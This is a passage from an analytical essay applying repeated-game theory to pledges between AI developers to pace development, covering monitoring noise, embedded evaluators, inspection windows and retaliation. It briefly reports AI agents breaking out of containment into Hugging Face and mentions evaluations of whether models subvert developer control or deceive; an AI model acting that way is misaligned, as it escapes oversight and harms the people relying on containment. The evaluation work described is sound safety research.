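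For a joint stop, this gain is the 10 from stopping on the agreed date minus the value of racing on until there is proof that the rival has stopped. For a firm that goes first, it is the value of stopping first minus the 1.18 from racing. In the range where a joint stop requires less trust than going first, this creates three zones of trust:

- **Low trust.** Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
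- **Medium trust.** The firms may stop together on a known date or race forever. Neither will go first.
- **High trust.** A firm gains by going first if its rival would otherwise race on. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds.

Faster news has opposite effects on the two ways of stopping. It makes going first less costly, so a firm needs less trust to do it. But it also makes waiting for proof less costly, so a firm needs more trust to stop on the agreed date without proof. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8.3 per cent:

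| Average delay of the news | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to go first | Result at 8.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7.3% | 26% | The firms can stop together |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | Both race until disaster |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% | Going first can pay |

Early stopping fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 units, but going first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Between these values disaster is certain, whereas a longer delay would have left the firms a chance to avoid it. Even with instant news, two rational firms at this level of trust could have up to a 30 per cent chance of racing forever. Such low trust is enough for cooperation only because racing is so deadly in this example.

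Better information has this perverse effect because the news is of compliance, and a firm can exploit its rival's compliance by waiting for the rival to stop first. In the calculation with k quarters, the news is of a breach, which triggers punishment. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* cannot threaten to start again, because a stop is final. Fudenberg and Koh expect that such threats could support earlier stopping if stops were reversible, and they are still working on that case. For now, their result is a reason for developers to set up monitoring first and then slow down on a common date, because if each may check that the other has slowed before it slows itself, both may wait.

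### When honest developers punish each other

The discussion so far has assumed that news of a rival's conduct may arrive late but is always accurate. However, the pace of AI research is hard to measure even from inside a company. From August to October 2026, staff of the non-profit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other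 developers' models.

If Anthropic and a rival had promised not to exceed 1.5 times their earlier pace, the rival could not have been sure whether Anthropic had complied, even with all of METR's figures.

Developers might instead promise not to expand the staff and computing power they devote to capabilities. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. A developer could therefore keep its promise and still release a surprisingly strong model, because its existing models had become better research assistants or because of a lucky improvement in training. A rival would see the jump in capability but could not tell whether it came from a secret race.

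Cartels face the same difficulty. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, describes firms that see the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that a member has cheated or merely that demand is weak. The firms agree that whenever the price falls below a certain level, all of them will compete for a fixed time and then cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so when the price falls, every firm knows that weak demand is the cause. They start the price war anyway, because if they let the low price pass, cheating would carry no penalty and a firm might well cause the next one by cheating.

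In the running example, suppose a suspicious jump occurs in 10 per cent of quarters when both developers comply and in 90 per cent when one of them races. After each jump, both race for a fixed number of quarters and then return to the pledge. A one-quarter race is too short to deter cheating, because a developer that cheats gains 2 and loses only 1.2 on average. A two-quarter race is just long enough, because it raises the average loss to 2.1. Because of false alarms, two developers that never cheat will still spend about one sixth of their time racing each other. The pledge is then worth 16.1 to each of them, compared with 17.6 without false alarms and 13.8 if every alarm sets off a permanent race.

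Noise weakens a pledge more when the temptation to cheat is large. With T at 9, a developer gains 6 by cheating and loses only 5.2 on average from the threat of a permanent race. The pledge therefore fails when one honest quarter in ten looks suspicious, although it would hold if each developer saw exactly what the other did in the last quarter.

A temporary race between AI developers may also be harder to end than a price war in a cartel. Firms can go back to the old price after a price war, but two developers that have raced for half a year have more capable models, and safety research has fallen further behind. If the race has taken them too far above the safety threshold, they may no longer want to resume the pledge.

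### When slower information helps

Waiting for better evidence can help, because mistaken punishments are harmful. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), by Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce, makes this point by comparing three changes: making partners more patient, letting them change their behaviour more often, and giving them information sooner. If the partners see everything, all three have the same effect. If their information is noisy, more patience still helps cooperation, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when the partners are already patient.

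Suppose the two developers get a report every half-year instead of every quarter, and race only if both quarters looked suspicious. If false alarms are independent, an honest pair now races by mistake after one report in a hundred instead of one in ten. A breach in a single quarter is also less likely to set off a race, so to deter it, a race must make each developer lose 25 instead of 2.5, ignoring discounting. The average loss from mistaken races is then 0.25 per half-year instead of 0.25 per quarter, so it falls by half.

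However, the developers in the running example could not use this scheme. Even a permanent race would be a loss of only 9.8 for them, so they cannot threaten each other with a loss of 25. To do so, they would need a discount factor of about 0.94 instead of 0.83.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a lag, by contrast, delay can only hurt, because the information is exact when it arrives. An AI pledge can contain terms of both kinds. Rivals should learn at once if a developer begins a training run it promised not to start, but they may do better to wait for several measurements before deciding that it has broken a promise to limit its overall rate of progress and retaliating.

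Whether partners can react quickly and still cooperate also depends on the kind of evidence they see. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce considered evidence that arrives as separate events at random times. When the events are signs of cheating, partners who react quickly can still cooperate. When the events are signs of good behaviour, quick reactions destroy cooperation, because a short gap between them is very weak evidence of cheating. A serious accident at a rival might therefore justify a quick response, but a few weeks without a good report would not.

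### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making commitments to pace development verifiable. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Apollo Research notes that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. With only that access, they could not have caught a problem that arose earlier in development or judged how the company used its models internally.

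Embedded evaluation is still new. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least a billion dollars in the field over five years. Evaluators who depend on the company they assess have a reason to be lenient. METR took no money from Anthropic for its study of research speed, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

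Anthropic has opened up more than OpenAI has. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

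In its study of research speed, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public got the estimate and the range of uncertainty but could not check how METR had arrived at them. A rival developer can't check either, so it can respond to METR's conclusion only as far as it trusts METR.

The study also showed why inside access is useful. In August 2026, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished text METR read was less definite. In that text, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public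 statement was not false, but a rival bound to Anthropic by a pledge on research speed would have wanted to know how close to two the estimate was.

METR (2026) had already compared Anthropic's public claims with unpublished material in May, when it reviewed the company's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR expected the public version of that argument to change in line with revisions it had seen, and said it would update its review if any other change affected its opinion. It is harder for a company to slant the public version of an argument when it knows an outsider has read the full one.

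OpenAI's four evaluators have narrower tasks. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These two pilots can check promises about testing and alignment, but they aren't designed to measure how fast OpenAI is developing its models.

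Another weakness of these evaluations is that they are short. A company can wait out an evaluator who leaves after six weeks, whereas an inspector who stays can deter breaches even while missing most of them.

Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. In early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that, as a result, Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

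Apollo could say so because it had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right may also help enforce a pledge, because evaluators can use it to report that a company has refused them access. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is training a forbidden model, but evaluators know at once whether they have been let in. If a pledge includes a promise of access, rivals can treat a refusal as a breach without having to establish what the company was hiding. For this to work, the pledge has to define the access precisely, and "employee level" is too vague.

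### What reaches the rivals

Embedded evaluators mostly inform the company they work in and the public. Rivals see the same redacted findings as the public, at the same time. METR's study of Anthropic took about twelve weeks from start to publication, or roughly one quarter. That is soon enough for a pledge with T at 9 only if the evaluators start looking when the breach starts. The study's estimate also relied on about a year of data, so a change of pace might take several quarters to become clear.

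Companies can publish figures on their progress themselves. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, over time. If an independent party confirmed that such figures also covered internal models, publishing them regularly would show rivals the pace of development more directly than an evaluator's summary.

Incident reports can test promises about security and containment. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders learned that the company had failed to contain a dangerous system. But a developer could race for a year without an accident, and a careful developer could have one through bad luck. Amodei wrote that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If rivals treated every incident as a breach, they would often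 punish one another by mistake.

Employees can see almost everything that an evaluator can, and a company cannot redact what they know. A whistleblower may reveal that managers cut a test short or started a secret training run. But a rival usually cannot check the story, and a mistaken or malicious one could set off a needless race. Employees who change jobs can tell a rival directly, much as Macaulay's purchasing agents passed on gossip about late deliveries. Confidentiality agreements limit what they may say, however.

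Computing power is harder to conceal than software. Data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, and rival developers often buy from the same chipmakers. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much capacity a developer has, but they cannot tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Checking a promise about the size of training runs requires the company's logs, and Anthropic says it cannot publish information about computing power and training. Better training methods also let a developer get more from the same chips, which would make monitoring more costly the longer a pause lasted.

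| Source | Promises it can check | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Releases and public tests | Safety reports; limits on released models | Everyone, but only at release |
| Embedded evaluators | Testing, safeguards and internal pace, if their access covers these | The company in full; rivals and the public after redaction |
| Incident reports | Security and containment | Often the victim first, then the public |
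| Employees | Nearly any promise, but seldom with proof | Whomever they tell, including rivals |
| Computing power | Total capacity; size of training runs if logs are available | Suppliers in detail; rivals only roughly |

An evaluator that works in several companies could tell rivals sooner whether one of them has broken a pledge. In early 2026, METR examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, with access to their most capable internal models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what it disclosed. The work ended in mid-March and the public report appeared in May. The same evaluator could instead tell each participant only whether all the others had stayed inside an agreed limit. This would cut the detection delay from quarters to days without revealing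 trade secrets. The companies would have to agree beforehand on exactly what the evaluator measures, and give up the right to approve a finding that someone had exceeded the limit.

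## How a shrinking future weakens pledges

Quick detection deters a breach only if the developers still have a future together for the breach to spoil. The running example compressed that future into an effective discount factor of 0.83, which combined a discount rate of 10 per cent a year with a 15 per cent chance each quarter that the relationship ends. It can end in several ways, and the breakdown below gives each an invented chance so that the product is still 0.83:

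| What shortens the future | Rate or chance | Quarterly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | 10% a year | 0.976 |
| A developer fails or a buyer takes it over | 2% a quarter | 0.98 |
| New leaders drop the pledge | 3% a quarter | 0.97 |
| One developer wins for good | 10.6% a quarter | 0.894 |
| All together | | 0.83 |

The cost of capital matters least. Doubling it to 20 per cent a year lowers the effective discount factor only to 0.81, and it would have to exceed 700 per cent a year to break the pledge by itself. The chance that the relationship will end matters much more. If it rises to 50 per cent a quarter, the effective discount factor falls to 0.976 × 0.5, or about 0.49. That is just below the threshold of 0.5, so a breach is worth more (5.95) than compliance (5.86). In the base case, the relationship has a 48 per cent chance of ending within a year, and the pledge fails once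 that chance exceeds about 93 per cent.

Some endings are milder than this calculation assumes. Inflection AI, a start-up that had joined the White House commitments in July 2023, lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft eight months later. A buyer can honour the promises of the company it absorbs, so that the relationship continues. New leaders can also honour their predecessors' promises, but a pledge that rests on an understanding between two chief executives is fragile because either can be removed suddenly. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. A chief executive who expects to leave next year also has less reason to care how a breach will harm the company after that.

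A permanent victory weakens a pledge more than the other endings do because a breach can affect who wins. Suppose the relationship can end only this way, and the winner gets a prize worth 60. If the race is decided in the quarter of a breach, the developer racing alone wins with a probability of three quarters instead of one half. At a 15 per cent chance of a decision each quarter, this adds 0.15 × 0.25 × 60, or 2.25, to the temptation of 2. The total of 4.25 is still well below the later loss of 9.8, so the pledge holds. At 30 per cent, the temptation rises to 6.5 while the later loss falls to 4.3, so the pledge fails. The pledge now holds only up to a chance of about 24 per cent a quarter, instead of 49. At 24 per cent a quarter, there is a two-in-three chance that somebody wins within a year.

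### Counting back from a known end

A pledge is more likely to fail if both developers know when the relationship will end. Suppose it will last exactly eight quarters. In the eighth, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. In the seventh, both can foresee that complying won't bring cooperation in the eighth, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to the sixth quarter and so on back to the first. The pledge would also fail in a relationship of 80 quarters, however patient the developers are.

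People reach this conclusion more slowly than the theory predicts. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one. Experienced subjects tended to cooperate until a late round and then defect, and with practice they defected earlier. AI developers will not get much practice, but they employ many people who already know the theoretical argument for defecting.

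When the end date is uncertain, the developers have no known last quarter to reason back from, so the pledge in the running example can hold even though the relationship will almost certainly end some day. But the uncertainty has to persist. If the chance of an ending is 15 per cent a quarter for two years and 80 per cent a quarter afterwards, the effective discount factor in the later period is below 0.2, and racing is then the only equilibrium. The eighth quarter becomes the last in which the developers might comply, and the pledge unravels backwards from there as it would from a fixed end date. Two developers could be in this position long before a foreseeable milestone if they expect automated research to settle the race soon after it.

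### Making the last quarter count

Unravelling also depends on what comes after the last quarter. In *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), Benoît and Krishna studied games with a known end whose single round has more than one equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both players race, so nothing that happens earlier can change how the last round goes. If there are several, and each player prefers some to others, the players can end on a good one if their partners have kept their word and a bad one if they haven't. Benoît and Krishna showed that, under fairly general conditions, a long enough game of this kind can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone.

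Suppose that after the race two developers must each decide whether to build their products to a common standard. Each does best to adopt it if it expects the other to, and not to adopt it otherwise. Both earn 4 if they adopt it and 1 if neither does. If a breach in the last quarter of the race would lead both to reject the standard, a developer that breaches gains 2 but then loses 3, or 2.9 after discounting. Both therefore comply to the end, and the pledge doesn't unravel.

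The threat to stop cooperating with a developer that breaks the pledge is hard to carry out, because both developers would still be better off with the common standard. The one that cheated could suggest forgetting the matter, and the other would be tempted to agree. The threat is more credible if the victim has a third company to work with and loses little by shutting the cheat out. It does not deter a developer that has won so completely that it needs nothing from anyone.

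A stake in the winner's profits could deter cheating even then. If the prize is again 60 and the race is decided immediately after the last quarter, a breach raises the expected prize by 15, in addition to the usual gain of 2. If the winner owes the loser half the prize, the 15 disappears because each developer gets 30 whoever wins. Cheating still gains 2, so the arrangement must also cancel the claim of a developer that broke the pledge. A cheat would then lose 7.5 on average, which outweighs the 2. However, a winner that no longer fears anyone has no informal reason to pay, so the claim must be one a court will enforce, for a breach it can verify. Existing shareholdings have a little of this effect. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and would keep part of the prize if Anthropic won, but Anthropic has no comparable claim on Google.

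### When the present outweighs the future

The future can also shrink relative to the present when the immediate gain from breaking a pledge grows. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner assume that demand varies at random and that the members of a cartel see its current level before they set prices. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom expects to be punished later, when demand is back to average, so the boom increases the gain from undercutting but not the expected punishment. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this pattern among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, and in cement prices.

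If all four payoffs in the running example are five times as large for a single quarter, the temptation becomes 10, slightly more than the later loss of 9.8. The pledge then fails in that quarter, although the following quarters are unchanged.

A lasting boom, by contrast, can strengthen a pledge. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) modelled demand that rises and falls in a predictable cycle. They found that firms have most trouble colluding when demand is falling, because the future is then worth less than the present. If the developers' payoffs grew by 10 per cent every quarter, the effective discount factor would rise from 0.83 to about 0.91, making the pledge stronger. Rapid growth in the AI industry therefore helps a pledge as long as both developers expect to share in it. The pledge is most at risk in a quarter that determines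 which developer gets the later growth.

### A pause that becomes harder to keep

Even a successful pause can wear away its own foundations. Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a 36-month pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. Both stop making their models more capable, but they continue safety research and keep installing chips. For each country, the payoffs are:

| | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
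|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

R is the payoff from an open race, called P in the running example. Gan derives these numbers from assumptions about survival, control and cost. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4. The two countries split control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

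A country that advances in secret has to get far enough before the other finds out. Gan calls the time in which the other can still react the *response window*, w. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times per month, so they miss it throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Cheating does not pay if

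C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T

Solving for m gives m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] measures how tempting a secret advance is. Here ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Inspection also costs each country ηm, and neither will pay more than it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most (C − R)/η. An agreement is possible only if the first number does not exceed the second:

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

With η at 27, the window must be at least 6.89 months. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, because the follower would need that long to catch up with the halted leader. Inspectors then need only a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret advance in time, so a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three.

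The window closes because chips accumulate. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, after diminishing returns, the capacity for research doubles every year. Neither country's models improve during the pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for inspection |
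|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough inspection would still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, because that much inspection would leave them with less than the payoff of 1 from an open race. The agreement can hold until month 18.9 at the latest. A rule that inspectors must discover any breach within ten months would look safe at the start of the pause but be useless a year later, because the follower could by then overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

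Two changes postpone the date when cooperation fails. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer. Gan illustrates this by cutting the 10 per cent risk by about a third, which moves the date to month 25.5. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement holds for as long as the game applies. The game stops applying at month 31.8, because only about four months of the pause remain, less than a cheat would need to catch up. If inspection costs twice the base amount, the two countries cannot reach an agreement. If restarting takes two months, the base date moves earlier, to month 10.9.

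The assumed risks matter as much as the chips. When Gan uses the takeoff scenario's risks instead, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and restarting is at first too dangerous to be a believable response. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so an agreement becomes possible in month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

In Gan's model, a known closing date doesn't make cooperation unravel from month 18.9 back to the start. Gan treats each review date as a separate game in which discovered cheating leads to a race at once, so cooperation in month 12 doesn't depend on a promise of cooperation in month 24. Developers that relied on the threat of withholding later cooperation would not be protected from unravelling. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make an agreement easier to keep, an effect the model leaves out.

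### From countries to companies

None of these dates applies to companies. Gan chose the national payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, and a company cares more about profits and survival in the market than about strategic control, and can't count on every rival joining the pause. But accumulating chips would affect pledges between companies too. Companies that had paused training would keep buying chips to serve customers, and could quickly switch them to a secret training run. A pledge with a fixed inspection schedule would therefore grow weaker even if everyone kept it in good faith.

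Leading AI companies are probably more alike than Gan's two countries, which leaves them less time to respond:

| Rival, at the base cost of inspection | Response window at the start (months) | Last month an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, base case | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, equal computing power | 4.4 | Never |
| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
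| Level, and a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Level, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |

If inspection cost half as much, a pledge between two companies with equal computing power and a six-month gap could at least begin. By Gan's formula, it would last about five months.

Inspections may reveal information that helps a company's rivals, which is likely to matter more to the company than the inspectors' salaries. Gan leaves this risk out of the game. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If each additional inspection exposes more secrets, companies may refuse further inspections sooner than they would if they only had to pay the inspectors.

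### How fast the frontier is moving

METR's best-known measure of progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the chart with longer and more open-ended tasks, and showed some capabilities still growing exponentially. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows about 1.7 times in three months and eightfold in a year. A cheat that goes undetected for three months therefore gains three quarters of a doubling, twice as much as with a doubling time of eight months.

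The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

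Progress on test tasks may also overstate progress in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Models are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

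Automated AI research is the development most likely to produce a permanent winner. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. From this, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that AI was making the company's researchers perhaps ten times as productive. Productivity has to rise much more than speed because research also needs computing power for experiments, and because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reached a similar date but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

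Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. Amodei has proposed an international speed limit on AI that improves itself, but ABC News reported that he ranked it harder to achieve than joint testing before release or a ban on a few dangerous uses. That ranking fits the theory, since a speed limit would have to hold just when breaking it might secure a permanent lead.

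Still, these findings and forecasts are about what AI can do, and a developer's effective discount factor also depends on what it believes will follow. An executive who accepts all of METR's published numbers could hold either of two views. If rivals automate their research within months of each other and ideas continue to spread, their relationship may continue at a faster pace. If the first to automate pulls ahead permanently, Cotra's extrapolation would put the developers past the two-in-three limit calculated above for a prize of 60.

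### How companies weigh the future

The available evidence on how firms discount comes mostly from other industries. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that large American companies required an average return on investment of 12.2 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, the effective discount factor in the running example would still be about 0.83.

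Stock-market pressure can make managers more short-sighted than their required return implies. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and 80 per cent said they would cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) found that listed American firms invested substantially less than comparable private ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. A developer under such pressure might cut safety research first, since it brings in no revenue that quarter. It might equally cut spending on capabilities, which would slow the race.

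A stock-market listing also creates an unusual quarter of the kind Rotemberg and Saloner describe, in which good news is worth more than it will be later. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026), so it sold only about 5 per cent of the company. If breaking a pledge beforehand had raised the share price by 10 per cent, the existing owners would have gained about $8 billion, but a later fall of 0.6 per cent in the value of what they kept would have cancelled the gain. The pressure to break a pledge is stronger on a company that needs the money to stay in the race, and on managers and early investors who plan to sell their own shares soon.

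The price is also indirect evidence that investors are patient. A valuation of $1.5 trillion makes sense only if they expect many years of earnings or gigantic profits almost immediately. Buyers who thought the race would soon end in catastrophe, or in a rival's permanent victory, would have paid far less. But shareholders do not decide each quarter whether Anthropic keeps its pledges, and some may simply have hoped to resell at a higher price.

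OpenAI will not go public before 2027, a delay that Altman attributed to safety work (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A company that postpones a large sum of money for the sake of safety is being patient, but a company that doubted the price it would get might give the same reason. The delay also postpones the quarter when OpenAI will be most tempted to break a safety pledge. Its rivals can probably see that quarter coming, because a company must file its plans publicly before it sells shares.

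## What can follow a breach: retaliation, reputation and antitrust limits

A developer that can foresee when its rival is most likely to cheat still needs a response that the rival fears. It can resume racing, stop sharing what it learns about safety, or expose the breach. A response deters only if the rival would lose more from it than it would gain from the breach, and if the wronged developer would follow through.

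If the wronged developer resumes racing, the rival loses the whole value of the relationship, 9.8 in the running example, against a gain of 2. Resuming also suits the wronged developer at first, because complying while the rival races earns it nothing. Commercial pressure favors resuming too. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), observed that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A developer that holds back a model to keep a pledge loses part of that income every week it waits.

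Developers also cooperate on some safety work, and could stop in response to a breach. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A company that lost such help would find some flaws later, perhaps after its customers did. But if a flaw could lead to a catastrophe, a developer that keeps quiet about it endangers itself too. The threat to withhold warnings is therefore believable for minor flaws, such as a trick that makes a chatbot ignore its rules, but much less believable for potentially catastrophic ones.

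Exposing a breach takes little effort and may win customers from the rival, so a wronged developer would probably do it. But outsiders may discount the accusation because it helps the accuser, who may also have to reveal how it learned of the breach. How much exposure hurts the rival depends on how staff, customers, investors and officials react.

### Why forgiveness can undo a threat

Suppose a developer breaches the pledge for one quarter and then proposes that both go back to pacing. The wronged developer would gain by accepting, because renewed pacing is worth 17.6 to each developer and a permanent race is worth only 5.9. But if the other developer expects it to accept, that developer can gain 2 by breaching and lose nothing afterward, so the pledge no longer enforces itself.

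In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin asked which threats remain credible when the parties can always renegotiate. They call an agreement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never prescribes one course of action when both parties would do better under another that it prescribes after a different history. The grim trigger fails this test because both developers prefer pacing to the race it prescribes after a breach.

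A penance can pass. After a breach, the developer that cheated paces for one quarter while the other races, and then both pace again:

| What follows a breach | Worth to the cheat | Worth to the wronged developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both resume pacing at once | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Both race forever | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The cheat paces alone for a quarter, then both pace | 14.6 | 19.6 |

The wronged developer now has no reason to forgive early, since it earns an extra 2 from the penance. The cheat gained 2 from the breach but loses about 2.5 from the penance, after discounting, so the breach leaves it worse off. It will also serve the penance, because refusing would earn it 1 instead of 0 in that quarter but restart the penance in the next, and it would lose another 2.5. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy is similar, since a firm that breaks away must then wait for the other to catch up.

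Penance would be hard for an AI developer, which would have to stop in a way that its rival could verify. The rival would race in the meantime, adding to the danger if it passed the safety threshold. A developer whose breach had won it a permanent lead would have no reason to do penance.

The problem is less severe if forgiveness is likely but not certain. In the running example, the threat of a permanent race deters as long as the chance of immediate forgiveness is below about 80 per cent. After a breakthrough that raises T to 9, that chance must be below about 39 per cent. People are also less forgiving than the theory assumes. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter found that subjects spent their own money to fine free riders whom they would never meet again. A chief executive who feels betrayed may also accept a loss to punish a rival, although the board and shareholders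 could insist on a settlement.

### Linking several dealings

Developers that deal with each other in several ways can threaten to end all their dealings after a breach in one. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this threat for firms that compete in more than one market. A firm that expects punishment in every market will cheat in all of them at once, so linking markets increases the total gain from cheating as well as the total loss from punishment. If the markets and firms are identical and unit costs do not depend on scale, the gain and loss grow in proportion and linking achieves nothing. Linking helps when the future value of one dealing is more than enough to deter cheating in it and the future value of another is too small.

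Suppose a breakthrough raises T in the pacing pledge to 14. The temptation of 11 then exceeds the later loss of 9.8, so the pledge fails. The same two developers also exchange warnings about flaws in their models. Each earns 1 a quarter from this exchange, but a developer that receives warnings without sending any earns 1.2 until the other notices. Cheating on the exchange gains 0.2 and loses 4.9. If the developers link the two arrangements, cheating on both gains 11.2 and loses 14.6, so both hold.

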